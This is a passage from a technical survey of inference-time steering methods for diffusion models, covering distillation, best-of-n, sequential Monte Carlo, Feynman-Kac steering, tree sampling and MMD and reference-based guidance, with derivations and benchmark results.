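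DMD trains a generator to match the diffusion model's own distribution with faster sampling, rather than steering the frozen model toward a different distribution. The generator usually starts as a copy of the diffusion model, but training changes its weights.

DMD also loses variety, though for a different reason from DreamFusion, whose objective is best satisfied by collapsed samples. DMD's objective is best satisfied when the generator's distribution equals the target, but the reverse KL divergence it uses gives only a limited penalty for missing part of the target. Once the generator stops producing some kind of image, there are also no samples of that kind for the score difference to correct.

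*SDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a term based on the Sinkhorn divergence, an approximation to optimal transport that is fast enough to compute on batches. The term matches a batch of the generator's images with a batch from the original model and pulls each generated image toward a weighted average of its matches. A second average, computed among the generated images, corrects for the blurring this would cause. Small batches make the matching inaccurate, so the method applies the pull only to images that a discriminator rates as unlikely under the original model.

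On 256 × 256 ImageNet images, the extra term lowered FID from 3.14 to 2.83. The Sinkhorn term alone gave 5.09, so it works better as a supplement to the score difference than as a replacement. Kim and colleagues also used LPIPS to measure variety for two large text-to-image models:

| Generator | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.469 | 0.397 |
| DMD2, an improved version of DMD | 0.206 | 0.161 |
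| SDMD | 0.348 | 0.301 |

DMD2 loses more than half of the original model's variety, and SDMD loses about a quarter. GenEval scores barely reflect this loss because the test rates images one at a time, on whether each contains what the prompt describes. On Qwen-Image, the two-step versions of DMD2 and SDMD scored 0.856 and 0.862, compared with 0.860 for the original model.

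## Sampling many candidates and reweighting them

Guidance and score distillation move samples along a gradient. Another approach is to leave the base model's steps unchanged, generate several candidates and select among them. Selection needs only the reward's value, so it also works for rewards without a usable gradient, such as a simulation of how well a drug molecule binds to a protein. It can also change the proportions of well-separated groups when the reward is constant within each group, which gradient methods cannot do because the reward's gradient is zero there.

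### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling generates n candidates without guidance and returns only the highest-scoring one. Let F(r) be the probability that a base sample's reward is at most r. All n rewards are at most r with probability F(r)^n, and differentiating this gives the density of the sample that is kept. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat q_n(x)=p(x)\;n\,F\big(r(x)\big)^{n-1}.$$

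The tilted distribution multiplies p(x) by exp(r(x)/α). Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank, so doubling every reward changes the tilted distribution but not the output of best-of-n. Best-of-n also multiplies p(x) by at most n, so no image can become more than n times as likely as under the base model.

In the example with two equally common modes, suppose the reward is higher in the left mode and the target is 90 percent left and 10 percent right. Best-of-n picks the left mode unless all n draws land on the right, so the left share is 75 percent for n = 2, 87.5 percent for n = 3 and 93.75 percent for n = 4. No n gives exactly 90 percent, and the right mode's share shrinks toward zero as n grows.

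To target the tilted distribution, one can pick a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(r/α) instead of keeping the best one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution then falls as 1/n. In the two-mode example, the left mode's share is 70 percent with two candidates, 83 percent with four and 89 percent with 16, approaching the target of 90 percent from below.

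### The cost of plain reweighting

Soft best-of-n is a form of importance sampling, which draws from p and weights each draw by the density ratio ρ = q/p. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in fairly general settings it takes about

$$n\approx\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)$$

draws, and that this number is both necessary and sufficient. The reason is that log ρ averages KL(q‖p) over samples from q. A typical sample from q is therefore about exp(KL) times as probable under q as under p, and it takes about that many draws from p to find one like it.

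The cost depends strongly on the kind of change. Raising the hospital's pneumonia share from 10 to 30 percent has a KL divergence of only 0.15, so reweighting is cheap. But a different X-ray machine changes many features slightly, and the divergences of independent features add up. Take a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and shift each coordinate by 0.5, half a standard deviation. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=100\times\frac{0.5^2}{2}=12.5,\qquad e^{12.5}\approx 270{,}000.$$

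With 200 coordinates, the number is about 72 billion. The exact correction for this shift is just a constant vector at each noise level, so the number is large because of the method, not the target.

The estimates only start to become usable at 270,000 draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that above this threshold the error bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many draws.

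### Selecting during sampling

Plain reweighting spends most of its computation on finishing samples that turn out to have negligible weight. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) drops such samples earlier. It runs K samples together, called particles, and needs an estimate ĥ_t(x) of the average density ratio h_t(x) among the clean images that x could still become. The simplest estimate is the exponential of the reward of the predicted clean image. The procedure is as follows:

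1. Draw K particles of pure noise and give each the weight W = ĥ_T(x_T).
2. Move every particle one denoising step. The distribution m that proposes this step can be the base sampler's own or a guided one.
3. Multiply each weight by

$$\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\cdot\frac{\hat h_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}{\hat h_t(x_t)}.$$

4. If the weights have become uneven, draw K particles from the current ones with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and make the weights equal again. This copies promising particles and drops poor ones.
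5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 down to zero noise, where ĥ_0 is the actual density ratio ρ.

The usual measure of unevenness in step 4 is the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², which is K when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

In the two-mode example with σ = 2, h is 1.59 at x = −2 and 0.41 at x = 2, so a particle at −2 gets on average 3.9 times as many copies as a particle at 2.

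SMC converges to the tilted distribution even if ĥ is a poor estimate. Along any path, the estimates at intermediate noise levels cancel because each one appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves ρ(x_0) times the ratio of base to proposal probabilities, which is the correct importance weight for the whole path. Resampling preserves weighted averages in expectation, so as K grows without limit, the weighted particles follow q, with p taken as the distribution that the frozen network and its random sampler actually produce. The quality of ĥ determines how many particles this takes. If ĥ and the guided proposal were both exact, all weights would be equal and one particle would be enough.

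The hospital has no formula for ρ, but a discriminator trained on noisy X-rays estimates h_t at every noise level, so it could supply these weights directly. If it had memorised any patients, that would distort the weights.

### Better proposals

*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe et al., 2023) introduces the twisted diffusion sampler (TDS), which uses plug-in guidance as its proposal. Each particle follows the gradient of log p(y | x̂_0), as in DPS, and the weights correct for the approximation's errors. Under regularity conditions, the particles converge to p(x | y) as their number grows, however inaccurate the guidance is. Wu and colleagues report improvements over guidance alone with as few as two particles. When they designed proteins around a fixed functional fragment, TDS often did better than a model trained specifically for that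 task. TDS requires a differentiable reward and a backward pass through the diffusion network for each particle at every step.

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents Feynman-Kac steering, which removes both requirements. It usually moves particles with the base sampler and scores them with factors called potentials, which can take any form as long as their product along a path equals exp(r(x_0)/α). With three particles and ImageReward as the reward, a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion followed prompts better than a fine-tuned 2.6-billion-parameter model and took less time to sample.

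The method helps most when the desired outputs are rare. Singhal and colleagues steered a text model toward toxic language, which is useful for testing safety filters. The base model produced toxic text 0.3 percent of the time, so eight independent samples would include a toxic one about 2.4 percent of the time. Steering with eight particles raised the rate to 64.7 percent.

For more ordinary rewards, selecting during sampling may not beat selecting at the end. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 denoising steps. They also tested their own method, TRI-TSMC, which learns a better proposal:

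| Method | Trajectories | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.233 | 0.428 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 |
| TRI-TSMC | 8 | 0.979 | 0.601 |

Best-of-n beat Feynman-Kac steering on both measures at both budgets. The reward scores are for the best image in each batch, so they measure how well a method finds high rewards. The convergence guarantee applies to the weighted particles as a group, so it does not cover the best particle alone.

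TRI-TSMC trains a small network, the twist, to approximate h_t and uses it to shift the base model's steps. Learning the twist from weighted samples is unstable at first because a few samples have nearly all the weight. TRI-TSMC therefore raises the path weights to a power τ between 0 and 1 and fits the twist using these more even weights. It chooses τ so that the new distribution stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. This limit is the trust region in the method's name. Repeated rounds move the proposal toward the target.

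For the images in the table, TRI-TSMC used two rounds of four particles. On a text model, with three rounds of 16, it lowered perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model) to 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman-Kac steering with 48 particles and 44.1 for best-of-48. Its score for grammatical acceptability rose from 0.39 to 0.73, but Wang and colleagues included acceptability in its reward and not in the Feynman-Kac baseline's. The text became less varied, as the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.83 to 0.77. The methods used equal numbers of trajectories, but training the twist takes additional computation.

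### Correcting classifier-free guidance with weights

Weights can also repair classifier-free guidance, whose samples do not follow the power distribution q_w when w is above 1. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derive the weight that each particle needs. Let τ now be time running from noise to data, let f be the drift of the noising process and g² its noising rate. The density of a correctly sampled diffusion model with score s then changes as

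$$\partial_\tau\log p=\nabla\!\cdot f+f\cdot s-\tfrac12 g^2\big(\nabla\!\cdot s+\|s\|^2\big).$$

The conditional and unconditional densities both obey this equation, with scores s_c and s_u. At each noise level, the desired density is proportional to p_t(x | c)^w p_t(x)^(1−w), and its score is s_w = w s_c + (1 − w) s_u. Since its logarithm combines the two log-densities in the same way, it should change as

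$$\nabla\!\cdot f+f\cdot s_w-\tfrac12 g^2\big(\nabla\!\cdot s_w+w\|s_c\|^2+(1-w)\|s_u\|^2\big)+\text{const}.$$

If the samples currently have this density, a guided sampler changes it at the same rate except that ‖s_w‖² replaces the weighted sum of squares. The weight has to make up the difference, which simplifies to

$$\frac{d\log W}{d\tau}=\frac{g^2}{2}\,w(w-1)\,\|s_c-s_u\|^2.$$

The constant is the same for all particles, so normalising the weights cancels it. Guidance already computes both scores, so computing the weights requires no extra network passes.

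This is the penalty in Jiang and Ma's formula with the opposite sign, so reweighting restores the share of samples that guidance makes too rare. In the earlier Gaussian case with w = 3, it raises the variance of the deterministic sampler's output from 0.25 to the correct 0.5.

In one dimension, this takes few particles, because the KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.15. With 100 independent coordinates of this kind, it is 15.3, and weighting only at the end would take about 4.6 million samples. Skreta and colleagues met this problem on Stable Diffusion XL. With resampling at the prescribed weights, the images in a batch were nearly identical, even in large batches. They therefore ran a batch of 64 particles for each image they kept, using 100 steps. In a second version, they divided the log-weights by a constant and resampled only in part of the run. A batch of 1,024 then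 gave about 16 distinct images:

| Method | w | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrected, prescribed weights | 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, reduced weights | 5.5 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The comparison used eight prompts and had no best-of-64 baseline, although the corrected methods used 64 times as many trajectories per image. The reduced weights did best, but they no longer target the power distribution.

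The evidence for the correction is clearer in a system of 13 interacting particles. Skreta and colleagues trained a model at one temperature and used the correction to sample at a lower one. The correction reduced the Wasserstein distance between the generated and reference distributions of interparticle distances from 0.189 to 0.048.

Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend the derivation to any suitable function of several models' densities. One example is p_1/(1 + 100 p_2), which favours samples that are likely under one model and unlikely under another. This requires the densities themselves as well as the scores. For a particle moving with velocity v, the log-density under model j changes as

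$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log p_j=-\nabla\!\cdot v_j-(v_j-v)\cdot s_j,$$

where v_j is the velocity of that model's own deterministic sampler. The algorithm tracks this quantity for every model, and for images it has to estimate the divergence term with random probes.

With 100,000 particles per model, the method closely matched known two-dimensional targets. Mattar and Freedman then combined a model of the handwritten digits 1 and 6 with a model of 1 and 7, using 50 particles per model. When the target favoured the first model over the second, the 6s received the highest weights, as intended. But log-weights differed by thousands between particles, so after normalisation a few particles can have essentially all the weight. The ranking of the images is still informative, but the weighted sample is a poor guide to the variety of the target, a problem Mattar and Freedman leave open.

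### Collapse to one ancestor

Every resampling step ends some lineages, so the final particles may all descend from one early particle. Even if K particles have equal weights and each new particle copies a parent drawn uniformly at random, a given pair of new particles has the same parent with probability 1/K. With four particles and five resampling steps, a given pair of final particles shares an ancestor 76 percent of the time. Uneven weights make this more likely.

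Copies made at high noise can still develop into different images because the random sampler adds fresh noise, but copies made near the end stay almost identical. A batch of four X-rays may then show pneumonia in all four or in none, even if the average over many batches is close to 30 percent. Keeping one particle per batch gives independent samples, but each one requires running K trajectories. A small K also leaves a bias, as in the soft best-of-n example, where four candidates gave 83 percent.

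The effective sample size doesn't detect this collapse, because resampling makes the weights equal and returns it to K even if all K particles are copies. Uehara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each particle proposes several next steps and picks one by estimated value. The particles don't interact, so they can't collapse to one ancestor, but the method also can't move computation from a poor lineage to a better one.

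Levy, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* that SMC lost variety without gaining quality. They used each method to generate stable crystal structures with about a million network evaluations. Best-of-n produced 1,000 structures, of which 30.7 percent were stable and 99.6 percent unique. SMC with two resampling steps produced 554 structures, with the same stability rate but only 84.9 percent unique. With four resampling steps, it produced 332. SMC produced fewer structures because Levy and colleagues estimated each particle's value by running it to the end, which took additional network evaluations at each resampling step.

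### Poor early estimates and tree sampling

The estimate from the predicted clean image takes less compute, but it is least reliable at high noise, when sampling determines the proportions of different groups. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) compared estimates with the results of 1,000 complete runs from the same noisy states of two-dimensional models. Estimates from the predicted clean sample and from a single complete run both had high bias and variance, which were generally worse at higher noise. Early resampling can therefore drop good particles almost at random, and a small population cannot recover them.

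Diffusion tree sampling uses the results of finished samples to improve these early estimates. It stores noisy states as nodes of a tree and repeats four operations:

1. Starting from the root, choose among the stored next states with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated value. Continue until reaching a node that has room for another branch.
2. Add a branch by taking a new random denoising step.
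3. Run the base sampler from there to a clean sample and compute its actual reward.
4. Go back up the path and update each node's value to the logarithm of the average exponentiated value of its branches.

This average is an estimate of h_t that improves as more runs pass through the node. For bounded rewards, the distribution of the samples converges to the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows. Once the tree is built, drawing samples from it requires no further network passes.

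Jain and colleagues tested the method with unconditional image models and a classifier as the reward, using a million network evaluations and 5,000 samples per class. DAS in the table is an SMC method that adds gradient guidance and introduces the reward gradually. The FIDs are on a different scale from those elsewhere, so they are comparable only with each other:

| Method | MNIST, single digits | MNIST, even or odd | CIFAR-10 |
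|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.359 | 0.123 | 0.486 |
| SMC | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.313 |
| TDS | 0.087 | 0.053 | 0.487 |
| DAS | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.241 |
| Tree sampling | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.195 |

When the target was even digits, TDS produced too many 2s and too few 4s. On CIFAR-10, its samples had higher classifier scores than those from tree sampling, but they were less varied and further from real images of the class. One would expect this pattern if the samples had collapsed onto a few high-reward images.

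Tree sampling is harder to parallelise than SMC because each run depends on the results of earlier ones, although one can process many branches in batches. It also repeats images if one draws many more samples than the tree has endpoints.

Levy and colleagues also show how to use a guided model inside the tree without changing the target. They multiply each branch's weight by the ratio of the base model's step probability to the guided model's, as in SMC. In one test, they searched for crystals that resist compression, using a model conditioned on high density as the proposal because the two properties are correlated. Without the correction, tree search found 302 suitable crystals, but they were much denser than real crystals with the same resistance, with a Wasserstein distance of 4.31 between the two density distributions. With the correction, it found 260, still more than the 237 found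 by an unguided tree, and the distance fell to 2.15, compared with 2.80 for the unguided tree.

Even with tree search, the unconditional base model produced no crystals with a rare symmetry found in about 0.2 percent of the training data. A model conditioned on that symmetry produced some, and tree search increased their number roughly tenfold for the same amount of computation.

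## Guidance by a set of reference examples

Particle methods need a weight for every candidate image, and the hospital can compute these weights only after training a discriminator on its 100 X-rays. Example-based guidance needs no discriminator. At each step, it compares the partly denoised images with the references and uses the comparison directly to steer the images.

### Attraction and repulsion

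MMD Guidance, by Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, generates a batch of B images together and pushes the batch toward a lower MMD from N references. It works on compressed codes. Write z_1, …, z_B for the batch's noisy codes at the current step and y_1, …, y_N for the references' clean codes. Replacing the expectations in the MMD with averages over the two sets gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac1{B^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(z_i,z_{i'})+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})-\frac2{BN}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,y_j).$$

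The procedure is short:

1. Encode the references once, and draw B codes of pure noise.
2. Take an ordinary denoising step (DDPM or DDIM) for every code.
3. From each result, subtract λ_t times the gradient of the squared MMD with respect to that code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to zero noise, then decode.

The middle term of the MMD doesn't depend on the generated codes, so only two terms contribute to the gradient. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the push on z_i is

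$$\frac{2\lambda_t}{B\sigma^2}\left[\frac1N\sum_{j}k(z_i,y_j)\,(y_j-z_i)\;+\;\frac1B\sum_{i'}k(z_i,z_{i'})\,(z_i-z_{i'})\right].$$

The first sum attracts the code to the references, and the second repels it from the rest of the batch, so there is no repulsion when B = 1. The attraction to a reference is strongest one kernel width away, and there is hardly any at several widths.

Computing the gradient takes little computation because, unlike in most plug-in guidance, it doesn't pass through the diffusion network. With guidance, generating 500 images took about 10 percent longer on two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt.

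For text-to-image models, a user may want cats in one style and dogs in another. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues therefore multiply the image kernel by a kernel that compares prompts:

$$k\big([p,z],[p',z']\big)=k_{\text{text}}(p,p')\;k_{\text{image}}(z,z').$$

References with similar prompts then attract an image more strongly, and images with similar prompts repel each other more. But this product compares the joint distribution of prompts and images, so the mix of prompts matters too. Suppose half the references are cats and half are dogs, and a user asks only for dogs. If the text kernel treats the two prompts as unrelated, only half the references attract the generated images, while all the generated images repel each other. The repulsion is too strong even when the generated dogs match the reference dogs.

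### The tests on faces and styles

The main test used a latent diffusion model of faces and two reference sets of 500 photographs, one of people in sunglasses and one of people in reading glasses. The classifier baseline learned to distinguish the reference photographs from the base model's samples. Domain Guidance combines the original model with a fine-tuned copy.

| Method | FD, sunglasses | Coverage | FD, reading glasses | Coverage |
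|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1220.5 | 0.31 | 702.9 | 0.81 |
| Classifier guidance | 1195.9 | 0.27 | 678.5 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 747.7 | 0.71 | 732.9 | 0.73 |
| Domain Guidance | 710.6 | 0.75 | 667.6 | 0.82 |
| MMD, attraction only | 941.5 | 0.73 | 954.8 | 0.60 |
| MMD Guidance | 693.0 | 0.79 | 574.3 | 0.85 |

MMD Guidance needs no training and has the lowest FD in both tests. Its lead over Domain Guidance is convincing for reading glasses but less so for sunglasses, where the lead is 18 points and the MMD result has a standard deviation of 30 over five random seeds.

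Without repulsion, the FD for reading glasses was worse than with no guidance. For sunglasses, removing repulsion raised density from 1.13 to 1.36 but lowered coverage, so the samples were crowding into the densest part of the reference set.

Classifier guidance did poorly here, as one would expect of a classifier trained on a few hundred examples. But when the references were 500 photographs of black-haired celebrities, it nearly matched MMD Guidance, with an FD of 628.6 against 627.6. Results also varied by style. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, guiding images for the prompt "bicycle" toward black-and-white pictures lowered FD from 354 to 241, while guiding them toward winter scenes lowered it only from 1,147 to 1,140 and made KD slightly worse.

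A few references provide most of the benefit. In the Stable Diffusion XL test below, the references paired each kind of subject with a style, such as cats with anime and dogs with Van Gogh, and the prompts did not mention the style:

| References | FD, Stable Diffusion XL | FD, sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1953.8 | 1220.5 |
| 10 | 1805.9 | 886.4 |
| 50 | 1731.3 | 736.7 |
| 100 | 1691.4 | – |
| 150 | 1686.6 | 719.4 |
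| 200 | 1674.5 | – |
| 500 | – | 692.9 |

The paper's table of reference counts lists 1004.7 as the score of the unguided sunglasses model, but the main comparison lists it as the score of a model trained from scratch on the 500 photographs. Ten references achieve 53 percent of the improvement that 200 do on Stable Diffusion XL, and 63 percent of the improvement that 500 do for sunglasses. This makes sense for features that every reference shares, such as a drawing style or a pair of sunglasses, but it provides little evidence about features that only some references have.

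### Whether the samples match the reference distribution

Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues present MMD Guidance as matching a target distribution directly, in contrast to methods that optimise a surrogate. Their theory covers less than that. It bounds the error in the attraction term that comes from having only N references. For a Gaussian kernel and one fixed code, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

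$$\frac{3}{\sigma\sqrt N}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

With 100 references and 95 percent confidence, this error bound is 1.03/σ. On the same scale, the attraction term is at most 2/(σ√e), or 1.21/σ, so the guarantee is weak at the sample sizes the method is intended for. The actual error is probably much smaller. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues compared gradients from small reference sets with gradients from 10,000 references and found that 100 were enough for a close match.

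The bound also assumes that the code was chosen independently of the references, but guidance moves every code toward them from the first step. A second theorem avoids this problem by covering all codes in a ball at once, but its bound grows with the square root of the dimension. For codes of 10,000 numbers, that bound would need millions of references to fall below the largest possible attraction. Most of the tests on real photographs also use a cubic polynomial kernel instead of a Gaussian one.

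Even a perfect estimate of the gradient would not make the samples follow q, because the gradient isn't the exact correction. The exact correction is zero when the base distribution already equals the target, but MMD Guidance's gradient is not, because it compares noisy codes with clean references. Suppose both distributions are N(3, 1). With DDPM's scaling, correct samples at the noise level where ᾱ_t = 0.01 have mean 0.3 and variance 1. The references still have mean 3, so the guidance pushes correct samples toward 3, and this mismatch disappears only as the noise level approaches zero.

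The obvious fix is to add the same amount of noise to the references. In a test on Stable Diffusion XL, this lowered FD only from 1734.3 to 1725.6, while clean references lowered it to 1678.2. The noisy references gave less than a sixth of the improvement, though Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues call the two results comparable. A plausible reason is that at high noise the two sets of codes differ very little compared with the noise in them, so the difference has little effect on a fixed kernel. *Deep MMD Gradient Flow without Adversarial Training* (Galashov, De Bortoli and Gretton, 2025) instead trains the MMD on data at many noise levels, so that it adapts as the noise falls. This method generates samples by following the MMD gradient alone, with no diffusion model to steer.

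Following an MMD gradient doesn't always lead to the target either. In a simple example from *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow* (2019), 1,000 points start from a Gaussian centred at 10, and the target is a standard Gaussian. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2, plain gradient descent stalled, and some points moved away from the target. Adding noise to the updates seemed to solve the problem. *Stationary MMD Points* (2025) proves that such a noisy version converges fast, but only under the assumption that the gradient stays large wherever the MMD is far from its minimum, which rules out getting stuck. In MMD Guidance, the diffusion model's own steps also move the samples, which may free those that get stuck, but no proof covers the combination.

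On Stable Diffusion XL, guidance left the generated images far from matching the reference distribution. With 200 references, it lowered FD by 14 percent and raised coverage from 0.11 to 0.34, so about two thirds of the reference images still had no generated image nearby. Coverage is usually close to 1 when generated images follow the reference distribution.

The conditions were also favourable, because Stable Diffusion XL had generated the reference images from prompts that named the styles. The model could therefore already produce these styles, and guidance only had to achieve what adding a few words to the prompt would have done. Similarly, the photographs of people wearing glasses come from the face model's training dataset.

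The first of two more demanding tests uses a synthetic mixture of eight Gaussians, with the target's centres outside the region that the training data cover. FD fell from 5.52 to 0.60 with 10 references and to 0.03 with 100. This is possible because MMD Guidance adds its push directly to the codes, regardless of how probable the result is under the base model. It is much less clear that the same push would produce good images, which have fine detail that a mixture of Gaussians lacks.

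In the second test, the references were paintings in the styles of Gustav Klimt and Franz Marc. Guidance lowered FD on Stable Diffusion XL from 1988 to 1564 and raised precision from 0.26 to 0.74, but raised recall only from 0.18 to 0.35. Most guided outputs were close to some reference painting, but about two thirds of the references were still not close to any output. The model had probably seen both painters' work in training, so the test doesn't clearly show how well guidance works on an unfamiliar target.

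Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues also guided only the last 30 steps and still achieved 79 percent of the FD improvement. They conclude that the late steps are especially important for matching the distribution. But if the run had 50 steps, as in their timing tests, the last 30 are more than half of it, and guidance can still change style fairly late.

### Other comparisons with examples

*Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that also combined attraction and repulsion, but without a target distribution. Its goal was for pictures of everyday objects to show the variety found in different parts of the world. The Vendi Score measures the effective number of different images in a set, from 1 if all n images are identical to n if they have nothing in common. The method guides each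 new image to raise the score of the set it forms with all earlier outputs, and to lower the score of the set it forms with two real photographs. Both scores use the predicted clean image.

On photographs from six world regions, this raised recall from 0.337 to 0.493 and precision from 0.413 to 0.424. Repulsion alone raised recall nearly as much, to 0.470, but lowered precision to 0.349, so the two photographs mainly kept the images realistic. The first score always rewards further differences, so the method has no point at which the output counts as varied enough. With the MMD, by contrast, the two forces balance when the sets match.

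Most other example-based methods come from dataset distillation, which tries to replace a large training set with a tiny synthetic one. In *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduce the average distance between each generated image and the real images of its class. They add the same amount of noise to both, which avoids comparing noisy images with clean ones, and compare them using the diffusion network's internal features, which may pick up differences that a fixed kernel on raw codes misses. But nothing in the method pushes generated images apart. A single central point minimizes the average distance, so very strong guidance would draw every image of a class toward it. Su and colleagues rely on the diffusion model to supply variety and warn against raising the guidance scale indefinitely.

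*DMGD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport instead. At each step, it computes the most efficient plan for moving the generated set onto the target set, and pulls each image toward the targets that the plan assigns to it. Every part of the target must receive its share, so the images can't all go to the same place. To save computation, the method summarises the target with a smaller set of points and adds generated images to the set progressively instead of optimising them all at once. The paper criticises methods that pull images toward cluster centres, because clustering may pick outliers or several centres close together.

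Wang and colleagues also prove that if the labels are correct, training a classifier on the synthetic set instead of the real one changes its expected loss by at most a constant times the transport distance. This justifies the distance as an objective but doesn't guarantee that guidance makes it small. On three ImageNet benchmarks, classifiers trained on their images were on average 2.1 to 5.4 percent more accurate than those trained on images from earlier methods that fine-tune the diffusion model. Accuracy is the right measure for dataset distillation, but a classifier can be accurate even if its training set doesn't follow the target distribution.

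*ManifoldGD* (2026) addresses the separate risk that the pull toward examples moves samples away from plausible images. It estimates the surface on which the noisy data lie near the current sample and keeps only the part of the pull that runs along that surface.

### Following the average of the references

Curvo and colleagues start from the exact correction instead of a distance between sets. Let τ run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at clean data, so that x = (1 − τ)ε + τx_0. Since the predicted clean sample determines a flow-matching model's velocity, the velocities of the target and base models differ by

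$$u^q(x)-u^p(x)=\frac{\mathbb E_q[x_0\mid x]-\mathbb E_p[x_0\mid x]}{1-\tau}.$$

This is the earlier difference of predictions in flow-matching form, and it is exact for any target. The frozen model supplies the second average. If the target consists of M reference images with equal weight, the first one has a closed form:

$$\hat\mu(x)=\sum_{m=1}^M w_m\,y_m,\qquad w_m\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-\tau y_m\|^2}{2(1-\tau)^2}\right).$$

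Each weight is the probability that the noisy sample x came from reference y_m. Reference-Mean Guidance moves the velocity part of the way toward this average:

$$u_{\text{guided}}(x)=u^p(x)+\gamma(\tau)\,\frac{\hat\mu(x)-\hat x_0(x)}{1-\tau}.$$

It needs no gradients and no extra network passes, and generating a batch of images took only 2 percent longer than without guidance.

The strength γ can't be 1, because the base prediction would cancel and the sampler would follow the exact flow for the M references, which ends at one of them. Curvo and colleagues therefore target a compromise between the two distributions, proportional to p(x)^(1−λ) q(x)^λ. Even exact sampling from this compromise would give the hospital X-rays somewhere between the base model's and its own.

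A constant γ = λ is correct for the compromise if the possible clean samples given x are Gaussian with the same covariance under both distributions. If the covariances differ, the average has to give more weight to the narrower distribution. For example, suppose the possible clean values are N(0, 1) under the base and N(2, 0.25) under the references. With λ = 0.5, the formula gives an average of 1, but the correct value is 1.6. A small, curated set of similar images is usually much narrower than the base, so the assumption of equal covariance is unrealistic. For a finite set of references, the compromise isn't defined, because the references have no density. Curvo and colleagues therefore treat the derivation as motivation for the formula, not as a guarantee.

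They also derive a version without the Gaussian assumption, for a target that mixes the two distributions in proportions 1 − λ and λ. The strength then has to be

$$\omega(x)=\frac{\lambda\,q_\tau(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,p_\tau(x)+\lambda\,q_\tau(x)},$$

which is the probability that x belongs to the reference part of the mixture. This requires the base density p_τ(x), which the network doesn't supply. Replacing ω with a constant changes the result considerably. Under the exact rule, if the two distributions are well separated, each sample eventually follows one or the other. With a constant, every sample follows a blend of the two.

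### Why the guidance stops early

Near the end of sampling, (1 − τ)² becomes tiny, so the weights concentrate on the nearest reference. The correction also grows because it is divided by 1 − τ. Strong guidance would therefore pull each sample hard toward a single image. Curvo and colleagues use γ(τ) = γ_0(1 − τ)² and switch guidance off at τ = 0.85. In their tests, a constant strength above about 1 oversaturated colours and distorted shapes even with this cutoff.

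In high dimension, the weights would collapse much earlier. If two references have codes with 10,000 independent entries of variance 1, their exponents typically differ by about 16 at τ = 0.1, when x is still mostly noise. One reference then weighs millions of times as much as the other. Curvo and colleagues therefore divide the exponents by the square root of the dimension, here 100, which makes the two weights nearly equal. The early guidance then roughly follows the plain average of all the references rather than the exact average the theory calls for.

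The method works well for features that all the references share, because averaging preserves them and blurs features that vary. In FLUX.2-klein, using twenty pictures of pink elephants as references turned an elephant pink, with the prompt and the noise unchanged. Other reference sets changed an object's identity, the drawing style, and coarse structure such as a keyhole-shaped outline. The references can also override the prompt. When the prompt asked for a pink elephant, a set of ordinary elephants made the result much less pink.

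Guidance also transfers shared features that the user doesn't want. The pink elephants had light backgrounds, and so did the guided images. Curvo and colleagues also blurred and compressed 20 pictures of zebras before using them as references. Guidance still produced a zebra in 62 percent of images, compared with 100 percent with the clean pictures and none without guidance, but variety, measured by LPIPS, fell from 0.43 to 0.24. A reference set of household objects produced no zebras but still lowered variety, from 0.59 to 0.48. The transfer of shared features partly helps the hospital, because its machine's contrast is one of them, but a hospital logo in the corner of every X-ray would be transferred too.

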